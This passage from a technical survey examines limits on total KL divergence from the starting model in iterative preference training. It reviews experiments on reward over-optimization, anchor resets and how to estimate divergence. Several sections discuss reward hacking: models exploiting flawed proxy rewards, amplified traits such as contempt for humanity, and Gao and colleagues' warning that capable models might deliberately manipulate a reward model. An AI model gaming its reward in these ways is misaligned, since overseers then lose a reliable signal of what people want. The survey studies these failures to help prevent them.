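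If the team instead averaged every round's final model equally with π0, each averaging would halve the movement accumulated so far. If no single round moved the weights by more than some distance d, no round could start more than d from π0, however many rounds there were. This limits the distance in weights, but a small change in weights can sometimes cause a large change in what a model writes, so the team would still need to measure the divergence.

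After each round, *TPMM-DPO* takes a weighted average of the models from all the rounds so far and uses it as the anchor for the next round. It learns the weights from the preference data, favouring combinations that make the preferred responses more likely than the rejected ones. An extra term rewards spreading the weight over several models, because without it nearly all the weight tends to go to one model.

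The experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a tenth of the preference labels deliberately reversed. A language model then judged its answers against those of the supervised model. When each round used the previous round's model as its anchor, the trained model won 56.8 percent of comparisons after one round, 61.5 percent after two and 59.7 percent after three. When the anchor was an average of earlier models, it won 63.7 percent after three rounds with equal weights and 68.4 percent with learned weights. Averaging earlier models seems to protect the anchor from errors in any one round.

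The protection weakened as the labels got worse. When half the labels were reversed, the method reached 50.1 percent after three rounds, compared with 49.0 percent for ordinary iterative DPO. The procedure for learning the weights does not use distance from π0, and *TPMM-DPO* does not report the total divergence of any of its models. The merged anchor may have kept the model closer to π0, or it may have produced a better model that was equally far away.

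In the same experiment, ordinary iterative DPO got worse in its third round, so rejecting that round would have kept the better model. A divergence budget would have done this only if its limit lay between the second model's divergence and the third's. Rejecting a round wastes the computation spent on it, and repeating the round with the same data and settings will probably hit the limit again. A team would need to change something first, for example by raising β, shortening the round or collecting new preferences.

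Stopping is the most definite response, and Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, build it into a system that monitors a model as it repeatedly improves its own work. Like a divergence budget, the system measures drift from the initial model and not from the previous version. The measure is not a KL divergence, however. It is an index that combines changes in meaning (with a weight of 0.38), in the overall distribution of outputs (0.29), in format (0.21) and in vocabulary (0.12). The process stops as soon as any of the following happens:

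- the drift index passes its threshold, which was 0.44 in the experiments;
- an output fails all the explicit constraints, such as a rule that code must be valid;
- the estimated risk of losing earlier improvements becomes too high;
- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
- the process reaches its maximum number of cycles.

Combining these conditions makes sense for preference training too, since a model can go wrong well before it uses up a divergence budget. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether the drift limit helped. Sahoo and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks. Each cycle prompted the model to improve its previous answer but, unlike a round of training, did not change its weights. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the threshold, while quality rose by 18 percent on code,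 17 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on truthfulness. They did not run the same process without the safeguards, and only suggest that it would probably have drifted more. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another.

### Current practice in language-model training

In long training runs, developers often reset the anchor as the model diverges further from it. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which describes prolonged reinforcement learning at NVIDIA, reports that the KL term can come to dominate the objective, so the model hardly changes. The remedy is to replace the anchor with a recent copy of the model and restart the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the same explanation for the resets in ProRL, another prolonged-training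 method, and adds that with a fixed anchor, training on checkable answers stalls after a few hundred steps.

In these runs, a large penalty leads to a reset. The penalty is large when the model has moved far from its anchor. Under a divergence budget, that distance would use up the budget and be a reason to stop or turn back. In prolonged training, the large penalty hinders further progress, and the reset removes it by setting the measured divergence to zero.

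Other developers move the anchor continuously. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed anchor with a moving average of the model's weights, which follows the model at a short distance. This change and a more accurate way to calculate the penalty together raised a small reasoning model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. A moving average discourages sudden changes, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move from its starting point, because the anchor eventually follows the model wherever it goes.

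There is now also a theoretical argument for resets. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) name ProRL and DeepSeek as examples of training with resets, and study how many tries a model needs on average to produce a response with the highest possible reward. In one constructed example, the starting model needs at most six. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO derive, nevertheless makes the best response extremely unlikely early in training, even as the average reward rises. Training then stalls, and the time it takes grows exponentially as the developer aims closer to the maximum reward.

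A penalty for leaving the starting model has to be weak, or the model could never get close to the maximum reward. But a weak penalty also lets the model lose the best response during training. Resetting the anchor between rounds removes this conflict, because the developer can use a strong penalty in every round to keep each step small and safe for learning, and the model still approaches the maximum reward after enough rounds.

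Huang and colleagues prove that resets let a model approach the maximum of whatever reward the developer supplies. This is useful when the reward correctly checks a mathematical answer. But if the reward is a flawed proxy for what people want, approaching its maximum is what soft optimization is supposed to prevent, which should worry anyone who relies on a per-round penalty for safety.

Resets may also help for a reason unrelated to distance from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares them with a fixed anchor whose penalty shrinks to β/2 in the second iteration, β/3 in the third and so on. If training solved each iteration perfectly, both methods would produce the same sequence of models, by the same algebra that Shu and colleagues use. In practice, the shrinking penalty did better than a constant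 one but worse than resets. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the model near the region found to be good in the last iteration, which a weaker pull toward a distant anchor does not do.

If that is right, a team could get most of the benefit of resets while still limiting the total divergence. The anchor would keep moving so that every step stayed small, and the team would use a separate check against π0 to decide when to stop. Kang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their capped refresh did far better than a fixed anchor with a lower β.

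Many recent recipes have no KL penalty to reset. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a model that operates a computer from the command line, Lambert and his co-workers found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version.

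Lambert gives two reasons for the change. First, much of this training uses rewards based on answers that a program can check, which are harder to over-optimize than the scores of a learned reward model. Second, when a model takes 20 or more turns to complete a task, the most urgent problem is a mismatch between the copy of the model that generates the responses and the copy in training, so developers concentrate on keeping those two copies close. Huang and colleagues show that the squared-error losses behind some Kimi models act like a penalty for moving away from a repeatedly updated anchor, so updates can be restrained even without an explicit penalty. But this restraint, too, limits only the distance from recent versions of the model.

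Developers can still measure divergence without penalizing it. Lambert shows the public logs of a run with OLMo-2-7B, an open model, that set β to zero but still recorded KL divergence from the reference model. Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence rose and then fluctuated. He describes this pattern as healthy and says practitioners watch the curve mainly because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. This is an informal check, with no stated limit or agreed response. If a recipe has no reference model, developers can track divergence only by keeping a copy of π0 and scoring the responses separately.

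Explicit budgets for total divergence are therefore very rare in published work on language models. Most methods use a penalty against a fixed anchor, a penalty against a moving one, or no penalty. None of the language-model training methods described above combines a moving anchor with a firm limit on distance from π0. Companies may use such limits in unpublished work. A team adopting one would have no established figure to start from, because the 0.005 that worked for Stable Diffusion measures a change in how well a model removes noise from images and has no equivalent in nats per response.

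## Does total divergence predict when quality falls?

Within one training setup, total divergence predicts fairly well when quality will fall. Average quality rises as the model moves away from its starting checkpoint, peaks and then declines. Runs with the same method and reward model tend to peak at a similar distance, but the peak moves when the developer changes the reward model, the training method or sometimes the model's size. A limit that suits one project can therefore be much too loose or too tight for another.

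### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues drew the first careful version of this curve in 2022. They used PPO to train a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. In most runs they set the KL penalty to zero and let the model drift. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the results:

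gold reward = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π0)

The gold reward is zero at π0, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The paper calls them α and β, but b is unrelated to the penalty β. The formula uses the square root of the KL divergence because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In these runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, much as in the steady-drift example. The gold reward rises with d at first, but b log d keeps growing and eventually exceeds a.

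The peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. Wherever that is, the formula implies the same losses for stopping too early or too late:

| Divergence at which training stops, relative to the peak | Share of the best possible gain that remains |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% |
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
| Ten times | −48% |

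A developer who misjudges the peak divergence by a factor of two loses little of the gain. Larger mistakes do more harm when the limit is too high. Stopping at a quarter of the peak divergence loses 15 percent of the gain, while stopping at four times the peak loses 39 percent. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore choose a low limit. The figures for very early stopping are the least reliable, because Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds close to π0.

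The same pattern appears in DPO, which has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models to summarise Reddit posts using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths (β). GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Runs with the weakest penalties often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data.

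Gao and colleagues' formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well. There is therefore better evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that this exact formula is right. For DPO and SLiC, the training loss and the model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses were much less informative than KL, and neither had much relation to the win rate.

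A 2022 result from Gao and colleagues also supports using a budget. When they varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. If that holds generally, a team that stops at a chosen divergence loses nothing by leaving out the penalty. But Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be especially sensitive to the training settings.

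### A better reward model moves the peak

The peak lies at exp(2a/b − 2) nats, so a small change in b can move it a long way. Gao and colleagues found that a stayed roughly constant as the reward model grew, while b fell. If a/b is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. If a better reward model then lowers b by a seventh, the peak moves to 148 nats.

With the reward model's size fixed at 12 million parameters, more preference comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

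When a developer retrains the reward model in every round, the best total divergence also depends on the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply if a and b stayed the same and the distances d added up from round to round. After k equal rounds,

gold reward = d × (a − b log d + b log k)

The peak value of d is then k times as large as in a single round, and the peak divergence is k² times as large, so four rounds would allow 16 times as many nats as one. They point out that this growth can't continue forever as k increases, and that the assumptions would need testing.

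Wolf and colleagues later studied repeated rounds directly. They trained Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, against proxy reward models with 70 million parameters, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the gold reward. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO, testing the model every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not seen. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that they ran with four.

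In one set of runs, each round restarted from the supervised model but used a newly trained reward model. In the first round, quality collapsed once divergence passed about 200 nats, and the gold reward fell below zero. In the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences, whether the reward model was trained on the latest preferences alone, a sample from every round or all the preferences so far. Training on all the preferences worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

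These are very large divergences. The experiment limited answers to 256 tokens, so 200 nats is an average of at least 0.78 nats per token, enough to make a typical token more than twice as likely as under π0. The 10-nat limit from the earlier example would have stopped training long before the collapse, but it would also have ruled out the whole range in which the better reward models had an advantage.

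A safe limit therefore depends on the data used to train the current reward model. A limit set just below 200 nats after the first round would have been needlessly strict by the fourth. If a later reward model were trained on poor preference data, the old limit could instead be too high.

Retraining the reward model did not remove the need for a limit, though. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence, most rapidly in the first round.

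### Continuing from a damaged model

Wolf and colleagues also compared three starting points for each round: the last round's final model, their mixture of old and new weights, and the supervised model. Later rounds began at a high divergence from π0, except in runs that restarted from the supervised model.

The runs that continued from the last model over-optimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged training, which had made the model's answers less varied. Mixing gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had over-optimized most severely did not recover. Mixing worked better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters. Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable, although it limits how much later rounds can gain.

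These failures probably happened because the continued runs built on a model that had already gone wrong, rather than because high total divergence is harmful in itself. Runs that restarted from π0 in the fourth round also reached high divergences, but their gold reward stayed positive.

A team that checks its divergence budget only after each round may find that the model's quality peaked thousands of steps earlier. If the next round starts from that model, a better reward model may not restore the lost quality. It would be safer to save checkpoints during the round and go back to one from before the decline.

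### The case for going further

The best evidence against a tight total budget comes from experiments that refreshed the anchor and measured the distance from the original model. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, named after the "trust region" within which each update should stay. The method uses either a moving-average anchor or one that is refreshed after a set number of steps.

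They trained Pythia 2.8B on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and varied β to produce models at different distances from the supervised model. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low divergence, models trained with a fixed anchor and a refreshed one scored similarly. As divergence rose, the fixed-anchor models' scores began to fall, while the refreshed-anchor models' scores kept rising and reached a higher peak further from π0. Refreshing the anchor in IPO and KTO, two relatives of DPO, gave the same result.

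DPO with a β of 0.01 and TR-DPO with a β of 0.03 ended with the same total divergence from the supervised model, but GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO model's answers significantly higher. The TR-DPO model also gave higher probabilities to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the training data. Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that it had shifted less probability to text unlike anything in the data.

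This shift was directly visible in a toy problem with nine possible sequences, two of which formed the training pair. Ordinary DPO made some of the other seven more likely, although nothing in the preference data favoured them. With a refreshed anchor, the preferred sequence became more likely and the other seven became less likely. These results suggest that where probability moves matters more than how much of it moves, which is what divergence from π0 measures.

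If so, a tight limit on total divergence could produce a worse model, because it would stop the refreshed runs at a distance where fixed-anchor models begin to fail, even though the refreshed models were still improving.

However, the gains depend on how often the refresh happens. The number of refreshes in the table below is based on about 1,256 steps of training on the conversation data. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO's answers and how often it preferred ordinary DPO's; the remaining comparisons were ties.

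| Steps between refreshes | Number of refreshes | TR-DPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8% | 40.0% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% | 34.6% |

The measurements of quality against divergence used either the moving average or the 512-step interval, which allowed only two refreshes, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a model after ten or twenty. Frequent refreshing can work in other settings. With a refresh every 32 steps, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model improved from 18.2 to 27.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following. But intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable, much as uncapped refreshing ruined the image models of Kang and colleagues.

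The quality scores also came from only 150 prompts, and a budget is partly meant to limit harm that is too rare to appear in such a small test. If a model gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 responses, a test with one response to each of 150 prompts would miss it 86 percent of the time. Even if the answer did appear, a drop from 10 to 1 on that prompt would lower the average score by only 0.06. The prompts were deliberately provocative, so they are better than an ordinary sample for finding harmful answers. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues themselves question whether GPT-4's automatic ratings are suitable for judging alignment methods.

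The measurements are therefore good evidence that a model can move further from π0 and still give better answers on average, but they don't show that its worst answers remain as rare. A developer who mainly wants higher average quality has reason to prefer refreshing with a generous limit, while one worried about rare disasters still has reason to keep total divergence low.

### The same distance in different models

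Similar divergences can also have different effects in models of different sizes. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model moved much further from π0 than the larger models did at the same settings, and it showed signs of over-optimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization and showed little or none with IPO.

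Gao and colleagues had found almost no such effect in reinforcement learning. Their models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same divergence. The results may differ because DPO uses the model itself as an implicit reward model, so a smaller model also means a smaller reward model, which Gao and colleagues found easier to over-optimize.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give a clearer example from a different kind of training. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for keeping its answers varied and unpredictable and doesn't require comparing it with a reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and tracked how far each moved from its supervised starting point.

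At a low learning rate, the smallest and largest models drifted steadily away from π0 without collapsing. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar divergences but over-optimized badly. It failed to beat its supervised version at any entropy setting tested, even with the learning rate halved. With an ordinary KL penalty, it trained stably at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the amount of divergence a model can tolerate depends on the model. Only the middle-sized model had trouble, which is an odd pattern and a reason for caution. They ran each configuration with a single seed, so some of the difference may be chance, and they tested only one task.

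They also measured the divergence between consecutive versions of each model. With the KL penalty, these steps stayed small, even in runs that eventually over-optimized because the penalty was too weak. Small, steady updates therefore don't guarantee that the model is still improving. With the entropy bonus, the steps grew over time, including in runs that at first looked healthy. The bonus increases whenever the model makes its own answers less likely, so unlike a KL penalty, it doesn't pull a drifting model back.

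Quality depends on what a model learns as it diverges, as well as on how far it diverges. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well response length predicted a response's log-ratio against π0. Length explained more of the variation in small models than in large ones, and more in models that had stayed close to π0 than in those that had moved further. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest pattern in the preferences, such as a liking for longer answers. A tight limit could therefore produce a model that has learned little beyond writing longer answers.

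### Traits that grow from round to round

Repeated rounds of training can change more than a model's average quality. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained them on their own output to see whether the trait would grow.

The DPO experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This imitates users who consistently prefer the newest version. Each round started from the previous round's checkpoint, which also served as the anchor.

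Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew strongly, and in some runs became extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and the tendency to give harmful advice hardly grew. A language model judge still found most of the answers coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When each round instead restarted from the original model and used it as the anchor, the traits mostly did not grow. They did grow with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, but stopped growing after the second round.

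This supports tying the model to its starting point, but it doesn't show that a divergence budget would have the same effect. Restarting changed both the model that each round trained and the anchor, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Roe and colleagues also did not report divergence from the original model. A model that continued from the last checkpoint but trained on documents it had written, without preferences, showed no significant amplification. Continuing from the last checkpoint was therefore not enough by itself to cause amplification, and the repeated preference for the new model over the old one seems to be an important part of the cause.

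A trait can also become much more common with little total divergence. Suppose π0 shows a trait in 1 percent of its answers. A model that shows it in every answer, but otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities, has a divergence of only 4.6 nats, the same as the 1 percent quantilizer. That is well within a 10-nat limit and far below the 200 nats at which Wolf and colleagues' first round collapsed. Roe and colleagues warn that DPO's KL penalty may miss slow changes in higher-level behaviour, and recommend that developers track undesirable traits that are popular with raters, such as exaggerated positivity.

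### Choosing a limit

A developer has to find the limit by experiment. One way is to save checkpoints at several divergences during the first round and have people compare each one's answers with those of π0. The developer can then set the limit somewhat below the divergence at which people most prefer the new model. The formula suggests that a limit at half that divergence would lose only about 5 percent of the gain.

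It may be possible to predict the peak in gold reward before reaching it. Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n sampling using results up to about 6 nats of divergence, and it correctly predicted the gold reward up to about 10. But such predictions work only while conditions stay the same. Gao and colleagues expect that their curves may no longer fit if models become capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. A reward model with rare but enormous errors could also make the curves inaccurate.

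A team that changes the reward model, the training method or how often the anchor moves has reason to repeat the experiment. Another project's figure is not a substitute, because the experiments described here give no reason to expect 50 nats of divergence to correspond to the same change in quality in two different setups.

Divergence is useful even if a team plans to stop training when human ratings fall, because ratings are slow and expensive to collect, while a computer can estimate divergence at every checkpoint without new labels. If the team has ratings only up to 30 nats, for example, a divergence of 60 nats is a warning that the model has moved beyond the range those ratings cover, even if its proxy reward is still rising.

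## How is total divergence estimated from samples, and how noisy is the estimate?

A team has to estimate total divergence from a sample because there are too many possible responses to check them all. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^2,500 possible 500-token responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, cite a proof that the exact calculation is hard even for a much simpler family of models.

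### Three estimators

An estimator is a formula that turns the two models' probabilities for the sampled responses into an estimate of the divergence. It is unbiased if its results average to the true value over many repetitions. Its variance measures how much the results differ between repetitions.

The simplest estimator is the plain average of the log-ratios, which practitioners call k1. For M responses it is

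k1 = (1/M) Σ ℓ(y), where ℓ(y) is the log-ratio of response y

The average log-ratio between the current model and π0, taken over M responses sampled from the current model, is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. Its variance is that of a single log-ratio divided by M. Log-ratios are negative for responses that are less likely under the current model than under π0, so the average can be negative when the two models are nearly identical, although the true KL divergence never is. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, tested this estimator, called k1, on two normal distributions with a KL divergence of 0.005 nats and found that a single sample had a standard deviation 20 times the true value.

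Schulman's remedy was a control variate, a quantity with a known average that cancels some of the noise when added to an estimate. Let r(y) be π0(y|x)/πk(y|x), the log-ratio's fraction turned upside down. Its average over the current model's responses is 1, because multiplying each r(y) by πk(y|x) and adding up gives the total probability under π0. So r − 1 averages zero, and it tends to be high when the log-ratio is low. Adding it gives

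k3 = (1/M) Σ [ ℓ(y) + r(y) − 1 ]

The k3 estimator can't be negative, because log r is never more than r − 1. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, k3 cut the standard deviation from 20 times the true value to 1.42 times. At 0.5 nats the improvement was smaller, from 2 times to 1.7, but Schulman still concluded that k3 seemed strictly better, and it became popular. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used k1 to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, while DeepSeek-Math used k3.

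Amini and colleagues proposed the third estimator. At each position, k1 and k3 use only the probability of the token that the model happened to choose. The new estimator uses the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. At every prefix (the prompt plus the response so far), it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds these up over the response:

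RB = (1/M) Σ over responses Σ over tokens t of KL( πk(·|x, y before t) ‖ π0(·|x, y before t) )

The initials stand for Rao-Blackwellization, which means replacing a random quantity with its average given what one already knows. The estimate is unbiased by the chain rule, and it can't be negative because every term is a KL divergence. Generating the responses already requires the current model's full distributions, and scoring the responses under π0 produces π0's, so the estimate adds little arithmetic. Storing these distributions for 1,000 responses of 500 tokens would take hundreds of gigabytes, so a program should compute each token's divergence immediately and discard the distributions.

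RB can have a higher variance than k1, although Amini and colleagues present a theorem that it never does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem does not hold in general. Suppose, for example, that πk writes only two responses, each half the time, and π0 gives each a probability of 0.1. Both log-ratios are log 5, so k1 always returns 1.61 nats. Suppose also that the two responses start with different tokens, to which π0 gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. RB then returns 0.92 nats for one response and 2.30 for the other, so its average is still right but its variance is higher than k1's.

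Such neat cancellation is probably unusual in real models. Re and colleagues tested the approach on KL divergence, entropy and several other measures, using pairs of models that included consecutive checkpoints from a preference-training run on Gemma-2. It reduced the variance in every configuration, in the best case by as much as taking 17 times as many samples would. They also show how to combine RB with k1. With the best weighting, the combined estimate is never noisier than k1 alone.

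| | Unbiased? | Can it be negative? | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1, the plain average | Yes | Yes | Variance of one log-ratio, divided by M |
| k3, with the control variate | Yes, if πk can write everything π0 can | No | Low when the models are close, enormous or infinite when they are far apart |
| RB, exact next-token divergences | Yes | No | Usually lower than k1, but not always |

### A test on film reviews

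Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a small model trained to write favourable film reviews. The starting model was GPT-2, already fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. They trained it further with DPO on 5,000 examples, using a sentiment classifier to choose the more positive response in each pair. They then used the first two to eight tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and generated 4,000 continuations of each. Splitting the continuations into small batches showed how much each estimator varied.

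| Estimator | 1 response per prompt | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| k3 with the best weight on the control variate | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| RB | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures are in nats, and the second number is a standard deviation. RB's standard deviation was about two-thirds of k1's, so RB needed roughly half as many responses for the same precision. The standard version of k3 was about 16 times noisier than k1, and its average was also wrong.

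The ±0.16 appears to describe an average over all 512 prompts, so a single response would have a standard deviation about √512 times as large, or 3.6 nats. Reducing the error of the average to 0.1 nats on these prompts would take about 1,300 responses with k1 or 620 with RB. The error would be larger for prompts in general, because the experiment used the same 512 prompts throughout and so left out variation between sets of prompts.

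### How the error grows

In the steady-drift example, each round moves the average score by 1. After K rounds, the total is K²/2 nats, and the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of K. The standard error, which is the typical error of an average, is therefore K divided by the square root of the number of responses.

| Rounds | True total (nats) | Standard deviation of one log-ratio | Standard error of k1, 400 responses | Standard deviation of k3, one response |
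|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.25 | 270,000 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0.50 | 5 × 10^21 |

The error of k1 grows more slowly than the total, so the relative error falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. But the absolute error still matters near the limit. At 10 nats, 400 responses give a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to tell 9.9 nats from 10.1. At 50 nats, a standard error of 0.1 would take 10,000 responses.

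If log-ratios are normally distributed, the standard deviation of a single log-ratio is √(2 × total). For a total of 6.76 nats, that gives 3.7 nats, close to the 3.6 in the film-review experiment. But one small model is weak evidence for a general rule, and the formula fails badly when a few responses account for most of the total. In the rare-response example, where the total is 9.7 nats, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 4.4 nats, but the actual value is 29.

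How much RB helps depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose the 50 nats in the steady-drift example came from 500 tokens, each contributing an independent shift of 0.1 nats. RB would return exactly 50 for every response, because the next-token divergence would be the same at every prefix. If the divergence instead depends heavily on how a response begins, RB can remove only part of the noise. It measures divergence only at prefixes that the sampled responses reach, so it can still miss most of the divergence on a path the model rarely takes.

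### Why k3 fails far from the start

The control variate works only if r averages about 1 in the sample. When the models are far apart, r's expected value of 1 comes almost entirely from responses that are common under π0 but very rare under the current model. After ten rounds of steady drift, π0's scores centre on 0 and the current model's on 10. The current model produces a response with a score of 0 or below about once in 10^23 tries. In any realistic sample, r is practically zero for every response, so k3 becomes the log-ratio minus 1, and the estimate would be about 49 nats when the true divergence is 50.

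The problem would not be visible in the sample. The sample standard deviation would be about 10, as for k1, because the responses that make the true variance enormous would be missing. If one did appear, the estimate would become far too high.

The film-review experiment shows both kinds of error. Amini and colleagues trace the high variance to negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily but the trained one rarely did. They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability, but too few samples from the tail would have the same effect.

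Adjusting the weight on the control variate would not help much. For normal distributions 6.76 nats apart, the best weight reduces the variance by only about 0.002 percent, consistent with the lack of any visible gain in the experiment. Under steady drift, k3 has lower variance than k1 only below about 0.63 nats, and both of Schulman's tests were below that point. k3 prevents negative estimates for nearly identical models, but such estimates rarely occur at the distances where a cumulative budget applies.

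Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that k3 can fail at a much smaller divergence. They drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution and estimated its divergence from a wide one, which was 1.13 nats. To two decimal places, k1 gave 1.13 in all four runs, while k3 gave 0.81, 0.68, 0.66 and 0.98. In this set-up k3 has infinite variance because the sampling distribution is too narrow to cover the other one's tails. This is worrying for preference training because it often makes a model's answers less varied.

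If the current model can't produce some of π0's responses at all, k3 is biased however large the sample. In the earlier example of a model that has dropped half of π0's output and kept the rest in proportion, the true divergence is 0.69 nats, but k3 returns 0.19.

Most training code applies k3 to each token and sums the results, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes. This is much safer when the divergence is spread thinly across many tokens. In the example with 500 independent tokens, it would have a standard deviation of 3.3 nats per response, compared with 10 for k1. But it is unreliable at tokens where training has made the model nearly certain. Suppose π0 gives a token a probability of 0.5, the current model gives it 0.9999, and only one other token is possible. The divergence there is 0.69 nats, but token-level k3 returns 0.19 almost every time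 and about 4,990 once in 10,000 samples.

If each response contains 20 such tokens and is otherwise unchanged, the total divergence is 13.8 nats. But a sample of 400 responses has a 45 percent chance of containing none of the rare alternatives. The k3 estimate would then be 3.9 nats, and a team with a 10-nat budget would approve a model that had exceeded it. The k1 estimate from the same sample would be 13.9 nats.

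### The value and its gradient

Much recent research on these estimators is about estimating the gradient of the divergence, which an optimiser that penalises divergence uses to adjust the weights. A budget needs only the value. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a formula can be good for estimating the value but useless for the gradient. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages to zero, so it doesn't restrain the model. For a single choice, differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

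A third formula, k2, is half the squared log-ratio. Its value is biased, but Liu and colleagues recommend it as a training loss because its gradient is correct when the samples come from the current model. It would be unsuitable for tracking a divergence budget. After ten rounds of steady drift, k2 applied to whole responses would average 1,300 nats instead of the true 50. A team therefore needs to know which formula produced the "KL" on its training dashboard before comparing it with a limit.

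The choice of penalty affects training. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics and got better results when the gradient was unbiased. Amini and colleagues found that a gradient version of RB produced 76 percent of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence. But a team can train with any of these penalties, or none, and still measure the total correctly afterwards.

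### Where bias comes from

Taking more responses reduces noise but does not correct a consistent error in how a team collects or scores them.

The responses must come from the model under test. In the steady-drift example, scoring π10 on responses from π9 gives an average log-ratio of 40 nats instead of 50, even though the two models are only one round apart. On π0's own responses the average would be −50. Switching to k3 does not help, because on tokens that the model under test did not generate, it estimates neither direction of KL divergence, according to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a page in the documentation for PyTorch's machine-learning library. Figures from ordinary DPO have the same problem because it trains on a fixed set of responses.

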